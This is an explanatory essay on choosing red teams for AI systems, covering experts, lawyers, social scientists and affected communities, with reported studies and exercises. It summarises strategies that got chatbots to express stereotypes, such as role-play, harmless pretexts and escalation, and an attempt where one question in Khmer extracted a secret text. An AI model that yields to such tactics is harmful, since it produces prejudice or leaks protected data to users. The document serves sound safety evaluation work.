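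Novices are useful for testing accidents as well as attacks. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer wants to know whether pharmacists will catch the assistant's mistakes. A children's pharmacist with twenty years' experience will spot an adult dose at once, but the pharmacist on duty at night may be newly qualified. The developer could give 60 newly qualified pharmacists the same set of prescriptions, let half use the assistant, insert a few dangerous answers into its output and count how many overdoses each group approves. If the group with the assistant approves more, the assistant is making its users worse at catching overdoses.

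### Designing, acting and judging

Every test needs someone to design it, someone to act as the user or attacker, and someone to judge the result. On small red teams, one person often fills all three roles. But the best person for one role may be a bad choice for another, and the studies above divide the roles in quite different ways.

| Test | Designer | User or attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
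| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Security and AI experts | The same experts | The same experts, by showing that the attack worked |
| Chang and colleagues | Researchers, with clinicians and technical staff choosing the cases | Clinicians, students and technical staff | The participants, then six medical students |
| Belli and colleagues | Clinicians and academics | An AI model | An AI model using the clinicians' questions |
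| Hong and colleagues | Researchers, advised by specialists | Novices | Laboratory staff using fixed measurements |

Having different people ask the questions and judge the answers can make a large difference to what a test finds. A tester will discover the pharmacy assistant's default weight of 70 kilograms only if a question leaves out the patient's weight and the judge recognises that the answer is dangerous. Suppose trainee pharmacists forget the weight in 20 of every 100 questions about newborns, but recognise only one overdose in ten. If they do both jobs, they will find the flaw about twice in 100 questions.

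An experienced children's pharmacist would recognise 95% of the overdoses but forget the weight only once in 100 questions. Working alone, she would find the flaw about once. If the trainees ask the questions and she reads the answers, they will find it 19 times:

chance of finding the flaw = chance of triggering it × chance of recognising it

The children's pharmacist could leave the weight out on purpose, but only if someone had already thought of that flaw. If the test's designer gives the trainees finished questions that all include a weight, the trainees can't make their natural mistakes, and the judge will see only correct doses. If the designer forgets about newborns, it will make little difference who asks the questions or judges the answers.

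The roles also need different amounts of time from people who are hard to find. Chang's six reviewers made at least 3,008 assessments, about 500 each, because two reviewers read each answer. Designing a test may take a specialist only a few days, and an hour spent pointing out that the test leaves out newborns could be more useful than a week of marking. When money is short, it is better to cut spending on judging than on design.

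Some results need no expert judge. CAISI's team could show that its attack worked by carrying it out, and Hong's staff could count living cells. Most questions about whether an answer is dangerous can't be settled this way, so the judge's independence matters as much as the judge's knowledge.

Judges can't favour one side if they don't know which side they are judging. Two of the funders of Hong and colleagues' trial, including the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on its advisory board. They had a say in aspects of the trial's design but no authority over it. Blind scoring kept anyone's hopes for AI from affecting the measurements. The pharmacy assistant's developer could likewise mix the assistant's answers with ones written by human pharmacists, remove anything that reveals the source and ask the children's pharmacist to mark them all.

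## What do lawyers and social scientists add?

A children's pharmacist can tell whether the AI pharmacy assistant has recommended a dangerous dose. She probably doesn't know whether the law treats that recommendation as medical advice, or how to test whether the assistant recommends weaker pain relief for some ethnic groups than for others. A lawyer can help with the legal question, and a social scientist can design the test.

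### Turning legal duties into tests

The usual safety categories only partly overlap with the law. Slides by the law firm DLA Piper (2024) pair "toxicity" with unlawful discrimination, and educational information with practising law, medicine or finance without a licence. A hiring tool could discriminate against applicants while being polite to all of them, and a chatbot that insults everyone equally may not be breaking any law.

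Before a test, a lawyer can turn a legal duty into a question that testers can answer. For a hiring tool, the question might be what share of men and what share of women it recommends. If it recommends 50% of the men and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, but it doesn't settle a case.

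To test for unlicensed advice, testers need to know when general information becomes advice to a particular person. Suppose the developer plans a version of the pharmacy assistant for patients. Testers could pose as a patient and ask for the usual adult dose of a painkiller, then add her age, her kidney disease and finally the question of how much she should take tonight. A lawyer can tell them which answers would count as unlicensed advice in each country where the developer will sell the product.

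People without legal training find legal judgements hard. Two interviewees in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* didn't know whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had infringed copyright. One of them had also removed 100 copyright questions from a widely used test set because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* gives copyright as an example of where lawyers can help, because they know how to judge whether an output is too similar to a protected work.

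Lawyers may also help decide which harms to test for. The law firm ZwillGen recommends drawing up a ranked list with data scientists, project managers and the staff who will use the system. But the firm ranks harms largely by the legal liability they could create, so its list may underrate serious harms that are hard to sue over, such as an assistant gradually making newly qualified pharmacists worse at their jobs.

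### One firm's account

DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes tests of a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and for doctors, and a company's in-house assistant. Lawyers questioned each system themselves, looking for answers that might break laws on consumer protection, medicine, privacy or intellectual property. Problems often came up in ordinary use. Replacing one component, such as the model that writes summaries, sometimes weakened safeguards that the engineers thought they hadn't touched. A small change in wording could make a general statement resemble medical advice.

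All of this is plausible, but DLA Piper sells the service, and the paper is labeled "Attorney Advertising". In it, the firm names no clients and doesn't say how many flaws its lawyers found. It reports that they uncovered legal risks more effectively than its automated methods did, but gives no figures. It also doesn't compare the lawyers with engineers working from a good legal checklist, who would probably cost less.

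### What testers may make and keep

Red teamers sometimes try to make a system produce things that are illegal to possess. In many countries it is a crime to create or keep sexual images of children, and a tester's good intentions may not be a defence. A team can also run into trouble with privacy law if it tricks the pharmacy assistant into revealing a real patient's record, because the team then has a copy of it. A lawyer might tell the developer to fill the test database with invented patients, limit who can open the logs and set a date for deleting them.

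Outside testers also risk being punished by the developer. One researcher in the interview study said OpenAI had cut off his lab's access for breaking its terms of use, because the lab's red teaming involved generating harmful content.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, also called for standard flaw reports and a way to pass each report to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

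Such promises would help, but a developer can't make them on behalf of a prosecutor or a patient whose record the testers exposed. Someone also has to decide who is acting in good faith, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. If the developer decides, its harshest critics may get the least protection.

Confidentiality agreements meant to protect a developer can leave it unaware of safety flaws. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contracted testers often chose not to tell the company about a safety issue because they feared that discussing it under the agreement would prevent them from speaking or writing about it publicly. The researchers interviewed 26 people, observed three public testing events and surveyed the literature. They found interviewees through their own networks and then through the interviewees' contacts,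 so the study doesn't measure how often testers withheld issues.

### Who gets to see the results

After a test, lawyers advise on what the developer must disclose and what it can keep secret. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. According to IAPP, most courts protect a communication if its main purpose was legal advice, but not if its main purpose was business.

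A lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, shows how much legal privilege can cover. The plaintiffs say that Workday's AI screening is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over forty, and they asked for the company's bias tests. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), an order from a federal court in California, sets out the two sides' arguments. The plaintiffs said that any privilege covered only communications about the data, not the underlying facts. Workday said that the data was protected too, because its lawyers had to curate it.

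In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied on Workday's representations that its lawyers curated the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business, and that it hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday hadn't waived the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that says it tests for bias.

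Customers can therefore learn that Workday tests for bias but not what the tests found. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the tests, because the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contract gives customers ownership of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its hiring.

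Company lawyers who both shape a test and limit its record have a conflict of interest, because their duty is to the company, not to the applicants whom the tool may have rejected unfairly. Secrecy can also hinder repairs. Workday said it had restricted its bias tests to people who needed them to give legal advice. If the pharmacy assistant's developer applied the same rule strictly, the engineer who could fix the default weight of 70 kilograms might never hear about it.

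The best argument for privilege is that, without it, a company might not test for discrimination at all, because the results could be used against it in court. A secret test that leads to a fix is better for applicants than no test. But the law can encourage testing in other ways. DLA Piper points to Colorado's AI Act, which, as it stood in mid-2025, gave companies a defence if they discovered a violation through red teaming and then fixed it. A company would presumably have to reveal something about the test to use that defence.

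Judge Beeler's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but other rulings have also protected records of AI testing. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a December 2025 decision in a case between music publishers and Anthropic. The court treated the prompts and settings used in an investigation as lawyers' work product, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question an AI system. Secrecy about prompts makes results hard to interpret, because readers may not know whether ten harmful answers came from 20 prompts or 10,000.

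A developer could reduce the conflict by separating the two jobs. The red team would keep an ordinary record of what it asked and found, which engineers and outside evaluators could read, and the lawyers would write confidential advice about what the findings mean for the company. The company would then probably have to hand over the red team's record if someone sued. Its lawyers may well object to that, which is a good reason for someone else to decide whether to separate the jobs.

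### Making "biased" measurable

Nearly everyone agrees that the pharmacy assistant shouldn't reveal a patient's address, but people disagree about what counts as unfair. Social scientists have long experience of turning disputed ideas like fairness into things they can measure.

Suppose a nurse complains that the assistant gives "biased answers" about pain. A social scientist would ask which patients she means, whom she is comparing them with, and how they are worse off. The complaint might then become the question "If two patients differ only in their recorded ethnicity, how often does the assistant recommend a lower dose of painkiller for the Black patient than for the white one?"

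The team writes 400 realistic cases and submits each one twice, changing only the patient's ethnicity.

| Result | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Same dose for both patients | 340 |
| Lower dose for the Black patient | 42 |
| Lower dose for the white patient | 18 |

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of these differences are noise. But if ethnicity made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should split roughly 30 to 30. A split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. The net difference is 24 pairs out of 400, or 6%. The hospital should decide before it sees that figure how large a gap it would accept, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the test finds.

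If the nurse's complaint is that the assistant sounds dismissive, people have to judge the answers. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers. They both call 10 dismissive and 80 acceptable, and each flags five that the other accepts. They agree 90% of the time, which sounds excellent. But each rater flags only 15% of the answers, so they would agree 74.5% of the time even if they flagged that many at random. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

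kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low score may mean that the question is vague, and the team should then rewrite it. It may also mean that the raters understand the question but disagree, in which case training them to give the same answer would only hide the disagreement.

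The choice of raters matters for the same reason. If five of 100 raters are Black, and only they find an answer insulting, a majority vote will pass it by 95 to 5. A social scientist would recruit enough people from each group to compare the groups, and would report each group's ratings separately.

### How people build tests now

The interview study found little of this in practice. Its researchers invited 76 people who had published collections of red-teaming prompts or used them in research, and 22 agreed to take part. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one thought that the field "could naturally collaborate" with the humanities and social sciences.

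Ten of the interviewees reused other people's prompts and often adopted the creators' ideas of harm along with them. One noticed that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly the same actions reworded. Another, building a test about stigma, asked people and read papers, then kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Eight interviewees had people check at least some of the results, but most of the 22 interviewees described no particular criteria for choosing those people.

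Only three interviewees came from industry, so company red teams may work differently. Microsoft's team, for example, has consulted psychologists and sociologists. The study also doesn't measure how many flaws the tests miss, since it only describes how people make them.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red teaming with the early days of social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers and other staff to decide which posts were harmful, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Red teams could repeat the mistake if developers alone decide whose values count. The four authors, who work at Microsoft Research, argue from history and say that their essay doesn't rest on a particular empirical study.

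They also want researchers to study who does the testing and under what conditions, including the psychological harm it can do to testers. Working conditions can affect what a test finds. Singh and colleagues cite a problem that Anthropic's researchers had with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. To finish more tasks and earn more, some used a template that asked for an insulting word for one group after another. This produced many attacks but few new ideas. Someone who studies low-paid work might have predicted this and suggested a different way to pay.

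### Do they find flaws that others miss?

None of these studies compared a red team that included a lawyer or a social scientist with a similar team that didn't. The best evidence comes from research that borrowed a method from social science. Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing people the same message in two accents or dialects and asking what they think of each speaker. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this for language models, using text in African American English and Standard American English. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* notes that the models described speakers of African American English with more negative stereotypes and gave them less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements. When Hofmann's group asked the models directly about Black people, the answers were much more favourable, so a test that only asked directly could have missed the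 prejudice.

That is a measured result, but it shows the value of a method that an engineer could learn. An engineer could also test whole conversations, though a sociologist may be more likely to suggest it. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single questions, although the paper cites research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five exchanges in English.

Social scientists may add most by studying how people use a system over time, but the case for this is still mainly argument. One of Singh's interviewees, who audits algorithms, pointed out that people trying to break a product aren't using it as they would in daily life. He wanted researchers to follow up after release by talking to real users and studying how the product affects them.

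The pharmacy assistant might need this kind of study. Suppose it makes the same number of mistakes every week. In the first week, pharmacists check 95% of its doses, but after six months without an obvious error they check only 40%. The share of unchecked doses rises from 5% to 60%, so about twelve times as many mistakes get through. A red team that tested the assistant for two weeks before release could not have seen this.

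## When should the people a system affects test it?

The pharmacists, patients and parents who will depend on the pharmacy assistant could also test it. The usual argument is that people who have experienced a harm recognise forms of it that others overlook. For example, a father whose premature baby weighs 1.8 kilograms will notice at once if the assistant rejects weights below 2 kilograms.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes a tester who asked an AI model for a conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. The tester recognized a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each matched with a vice from local racial stereotypes, a pattern many readers elsewhere would miss.

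People often also argue that those who would suffer a harm have the best right to say what counts as one. Researchers can run an experiment to test whether affected people find more flaws, but not to settle whose opinion should count.

### Matching testers to the group under attack

In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google had 313 people in the United States attack a chatbot, judge the results, or both (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *STAR*). A computer assembled each attacker's instructions, which specified the rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be, and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women.

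Members of the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale. Both raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but outsiders also rated some conversations for comparison.

| | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
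| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Hate speech conversations rated as rule-breaking | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations rated as rule-breaking | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Only the gap on hate speech is too large to be explained by chance. The paper's text overstates the overall difference between raters. The text gives the share of conversations flagged as 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but the tables show 38% or 39% for outsiders.

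Group members judged hate speech more severely but had no clear advantage in provoking it, possibly because outsiders have heard the same insults and can type them in just as easily. Recognising a veiled insult is harder, and members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Disclaimers reassured outsiders more easily. But outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass, so a team of only group members might miss something too.

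A higher rate of flagging doesn't prove better judgement, because these conversations have no established correct ratings. Members and outsiders also rated mostly different conversations (only 17% had ratings from both), which could explain part of the gap. The result on judging does fit earlier research that Weidinger and colleagues cite, in which raters' race, gender and region influenced what they found objectionable.

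When two raters' ratings differed widely, a third person from the same group read both explanations and gave a verdict, and the researchers kept all three judgments. The raters' disagreements show why one person can't speak for a group. Across the study, their agreement was 0.50 out of 1 after correcting for chance. For instance, some thought a short story could promote a stereotype, while others thought it could only describe one.

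This objection matters less when the aim is to find flaws than when it is to measure opinion. Suppose 30% of patients with kidney disease would misread one of the assistant's instructions. A single patient has a 30% chance of exposing the problem, and five together have an 83% chance. But five patients are too few to establish that the figure is 30%, which would take the kind of sampling a social scientist would design.

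### Twenty graduates in South Korea

In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers, relatives and even blind dates may assume that their graduates are less able. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to make chatbots express that prejudice. (This is a different Kim from the one whose group compared models' exam answers.)

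The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described how the stereotype had hurt them and filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers turned away seven people who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, and gave them information about counselling. This was a sensible precaution, but it may have excluded some of the people who knew the harm best. These seven exclusions account for little of the drop from 117 to 20.

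Each participant had 20 minutes of training and then 45 minutes to attack a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, using a sheet of sample prompts they could adapt. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 unclear.

Their most common strategy was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced person, such as a sneering job interviewer. They used it in 37 attempts, 26 of which worked. All six attempts that gave the chatbot an innocent reason to be offensive succeeded, including a request to list a snob's likely remarks so a friend could prepare for them. All nine attempts to push an already hostile chatbot further also succeeded. Telling the chatbot to report what people say online worked in only 7 of 16 attempts. These numbers are too small to rank the strategies reliably.

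Many of the attacks drew on participants' own experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in his area wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot for a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor, then phones a friend to criticize him. The chatbot added its own insults about the tutor's shabby looks and lack of confidence.

Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted as realistic. In 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination against *jibangdae* graduates as a fact of life, without criticising it. Some answers advised the user to overcome it through personal effort. Participants consistently called that advice harmful because it treated the prejudice as the victim's problem to solve.

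One participant said that without having experienced the stereotype, "you can't ask deeper questions." The study can't show whether she was right, because nobody from a prestigious university did the same task and the participants graded their own attempts. A comparison group might have found just as much. In Weidinger's study, outsiders found roughly as much as insiders when attacking.

### What it did to them

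The participants answered psychological questionnaires just before and after the 45 minutes. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person. An effect of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The last two effect sizes are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | under 0.001 |
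| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | under 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | Not significant | 0.08 | 0.708 |

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Participants knew that chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing, so some took the insults as public opinion, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

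Kim and colleagues describe personal self-esteem as stable, but a study of 20 people would usually miss a fall of 0.27. They didn't follow the participants up, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted. They also had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much of the distress came from being the target, since spending 45 minutes provoking a chatbot to abuse anyone might be upsetting.

In interviews, the same people described gains. They felt skilled at something difficult, trusted chatbots less, and saw themselves as protecting others from *jibangdae*. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. One suggested that schools teach red teaming so that children learn not to trust AI blindly. Another felt hurt by the chatbot's answers and proud of getting them.

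This evidence of greater agency is weaker than the evidence of distress. The researchers didn't measure agency with a questionnaire, and the participants had volunteered for the study and were talking to the people who ran it. The gains also don't simply cancel out the harm, because a participant can be glad she took part and still think less of her university's standing afterward.

### Opening the doors in the United States

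Kim's group chose people who had one particular experience. An organiser can instead let almost anyone in and hope that the people it needs are among them. NIST tried this in autumn 2024 as part of a pilot called ARIA, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the public red teaming. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did.

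Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore dietary needs, and a travel planner state falsehoods confidently. NIST (2025) chose these tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones. A plot twist, for example, stood for private or dangerous information.

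Stand-ins let people without special knowledge take part and spared them from reading harmful material. But a system's success at protecting a plot twist may be weak evidence that it can protect a patient's record. The tasks also made less use of participants' own experience. NIST's scripted questions mentioned a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a friend in a wheelchair, all of which some people know from daily life. If one person in 100 has a condition, and those people are as likely to enrol as everyone else, a crowd of 457 will include four or five of them on average.

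Seven annotators had difficulty judging the results consistently. They assessed 508 conversations from the red teaming, from scripted tests and from ordinary people using the applications for their own purposes. Before calibration, they recorded 185 violations and 445 non-violations, and couldn't tell in 111 cases. The calibrated figures were 49 violations and 218 non-violations, so violations fell from 29% to 18% of the clear verdicts. The second set is smaller, so the drop doesn't show how many verdicts the annotators changed. But if trained annotators struggle to say whether a meal planner broke its rules, volunteers with little training probably will too.

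The ordinary users sometimes judged the applications differently from the annotators. In NIST's example scores, where 10 is the highest risk, users gave the travel planner 1.67 and annotators gave it 3.06. For the television guide, users gave 5.00 and annotators 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, so both could be right, but an organiser who collected only one set of answers would have missed the disagreement.

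Humane Intelligence and a government partner followed the online event with an in-person one at a security conference that October. They drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers online. This made the team more skilled, and the organisers say its members still had a broad mix of backgrounds. But someone can score highly by being good at breaking chatbots without ever having encountered the harms in question.

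The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that the in-person event found 139 new ways to break the systems, and that the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. The organisers have since presented the exercise at a workshop, but their short paper gives few results. NIST released a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026.

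### Nine countries in Singapore

Singapore's exercise, which IMDA ran with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, used people's knowledge of their own societies much more directly. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 people to look for cultural bias in four language models. Most were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six from Japan came from universities, a national research institute, the country's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association. They knew Japanese society well, but they hadn't necessarily experienced its prejudices. A professor in Tokyo may know a great deal about how employers treat people from poor families without ever having been poor.

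Before the event, participants met online, gave examples of bias from their countries and voted on which kinds mattered most. The organisers began with nine categories of bias, mostly from an American test set. The Indian participants added caste and ranked it first, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to favour the old over the young. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of participants widening a test's scope.

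A larger group then took part online.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Answers submitted as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Submissions that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted submissions per participant | about 25 | about 6 |

The online group's submissions were just as likely to pass as the experts', so the larger group doesn't seem to have been less accurate. Each online participant produced far less, but they worked from home and could come and go over 12 days, while the experts had set sessions with colleagues beside them.

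In the in-person event, annotators accepted 67% of submissions in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills and other factors may have contributed. The scoring may also have contributed, because staff connected with IMDA marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the regional ones. If local annotators are quicker to see an insult, as Weidinger's group members were with hate speech, the same model could look worse in Thai than in English even if it behaved the same in both.

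IMDA acknowledges a problem with consistency. The annotators had only half a day's training, had to label each answer as either harmful or not, and had different ideas of what bias is. In one disputed case, a user asked where a man from the Indian state of Bihar should look for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as narrow-minded, but many people do look for a partner from their own region. Other testers forced the model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have picked whichever group was named first, which the testers could have checked by reversing the order.

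The scoring rules also influenced the results. Testers got three points for exposing bias with one prompt and only one point if they needed three, so it isn't surprising that 86% of the successful attempts used a single prompt.

A second challenge in 2026 avoided most of these arguments. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated applications. Testers succeeded if they obtained the secret, so nobody needed to judge whether an answer was offensive. One participant spent over an hour trying 58 techniques to get an application's secret in English, then got it with one simple question in Khmer. This is only one person's result, but it shows how an English-speaking team could overrate an application's security. The new format made results more consistent by testing what participants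 could do with their languages, but it didn't use their knowledge of prejudice.

### When taking part changes little

Developers had already built all the systems in these exercises, which limited what the participants could change. IMDA planned to turn its findings into automated tests and made recommendations that developers don't have to follow. Drawing on earlier critics who ask who benefits from such "inclusion", Kim and colleagues warn that companies may take a community's insights without giving it protection or recognition in return.

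Suppose the pharmacy assistant's developer invites ten parents to try the product two weeks before release. The parents say the assistant should refuse to give any dose until someone enters the child's weight. That would mean redesigning the screen and the connection to the hospital's records, so the developer adds a line of small print instead and puts a photograph of the parents on its website. If the developer had asked them six months earlier, the change might have taken an afternoon.

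The developer can make this kind of tokenism harder by promising beforehand to publish what the participants ask for, what it changes in response and why it refuses the rest. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI for requests for access. Such a promise wouldn't force the developer to listen to the participants, but it would let hospitals see whether the developer had.

### Protecting and paying testers

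Most of what researchers know about protecting red teamers comes from studies of related jobs. Kim and colleagues cite research on content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from websites. Some moderators who review images of child sexual abuse develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, at levels comparable to those in emergency workers. Red teamers may be worse off in one respect, because they write harmful material as well as read it. Research on their mental health is still limited.

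In the cited studies, showing moderators disturbing images in grey reduced the strain on them without making their decisions worse, though heavy blurring can hide what they need to see. People who already know about a bias also tend to be less affected when they meet it. This suggests telling participants in a test like the Korean one, both before and after it, that a prejudice isn't true just because a chatbot states it fluently.

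Kim's group also used the trauma screen, a 45-minute limit, staff trained in counselling who watched for distress, a breathing exercise, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. Participants could stop at any time and keep their full pay. These measures are reasonable, but the study didn't test any of them separately, and distress rose sharply despite the precautions in place during the task. The breathing exercise and debriefing came after the last questionnaire, so the results can't show whether they helped.

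Changing the task might do more. Several participants felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them, even though the rules counted this as a failure. Kim and colleagues suggest treating safe answers as achievements too. Weidinger's results suggest another change. If outsiders are about as good at provoking hate speech as the people it targets, outsiders can provoke it and those people can judge a limited sample of the responses. They would still have to read some abuse, but they wouldn't have to draw on their own humiliations to produce it.

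Pay affects both fairness and the quality of testing. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour, at or above the local living wage, so nobody earned more by rushing. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, had a reason to reuse one template. Kim's participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. If the pharmacy assistant's developer pays a consultant pharmacist $150 an hour and gives a bereaved parent a gift voucher, it shows that it values the pharmacist's expertise more than the parent's.

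### Which jobs to give them

Affected people should help design a test whenever the harm depends on circumstances that the developer's staff and specialists may not know. They need to be involved before the developer fixes the test's scope. A few people are enough to add cases to a list, and they can do so without reading any abuse. For example, parents of premature babies could tell the pharmacy assistant's team about very low body weights, frequent dose changes and instructions that someone has to follow at four in the morning.

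The people a system affects should test it when their ordinary use might trigger the flaw. A patient who speaks Khmer or describes pain in an unusual way will ask questions that an engineer wouldn't think to write. There is less reason to ask these people to attack a system that may insult them, unless outsiders have tried and failed. Even then, they should do it only if they give informed consent and are free to stop.

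The judgement of the people a system affects is most useful when part of the harm comes from how they experience an answer. Patients can say whether a medical AI assistant sounds dismissive, and the red team should ask enough of them to see where they disagree. But patients usually can't judge whether a dose is safe, so if a mother finds an answer clear and kind and a children's pharmacist finds it dangerous, the pharmacist should decide whether the assistant may give it.

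Deciding is different because it requires power as well as knowledge. Suppose the developer can make the assistant refuse more questions, which would prevent some overdoses but delay pain relief for other children. No expert can say what the right balance is, and the families will bear the consequences either way, so they should have a say through representatives with the authority to delay the release. A patients' organisation should select these representatives and be able to replace them. The developer would still be responsible for the assistant's safety, and shouldn't be able to cite the families' agreement as a defence if a child is harmed.

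## How should a team be chosen for a given test?

The pharmacy assistant's developer could ask security engineers, pharmacists, lawyers, social scientists and parents to test it, but probably can't pay for all of them. The developer needs a way to decide who should be on the team and how much authority they should have.

### How developers chose their early teams

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied public reports of six early exercises. These covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models attacked at the DEF CON conference. The organisers used three kinds of team: experts they had picked, crowds, and other language models.

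The experts had far more time than the crowds. Two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months, while people in the crowds spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some crowd members kept using whatever attacks made the model fail quickly, and may have left harder problems untested. No organiser gave a crowd plenty of time and open-ended instructions, so the six cases can't show whether crowds search less widely than experts or just had less chance to.

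All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to cancel a release. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending cancellation, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. The developers may also have fixed the problems well enough to go ahead, but the public reports seldom give enough detail to tell.

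### Starting with the decision

A developer should first write down the decision that the test will inform and the result that would change it. For example, the pharmacy assistant's developer might agree to delay the March release if testers get more than one dangerous dose in 1,000 realistic questions. If no result would delay the release, the test can still produce a list of bugs to fix, but nobody should present the test as a reason to trust the product.

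CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A team looking for bugs can therefore stop when the money runs out, but a team whose work will help justify a release also needs to record what it didn't test.

The next step is to name who could cause the harm and who could suffer it. CSET's guide to threat models and testing tools compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears that someone will talk an employee into opening the vault, it might give the team personnel files instead. The bank would probably also want different people for each test, since someone who is good at picking locks may not be good at deceiving employees.

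The developer can then list what the team must know to design the test, play the user or attacker, and judge the results. Writing a name beside each job, with a reason to think that person can do it, helps expose gaps. CSET warns that the goals of a test may not match the testers' expertise, and that testers may not resemble the ordinary users or skilled attackers they stand in for.

Such a gap can be hard to see in a large team. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o before its launch, and that together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. These totals don't show whether anyone combined, say, fluent Korean with medical training.

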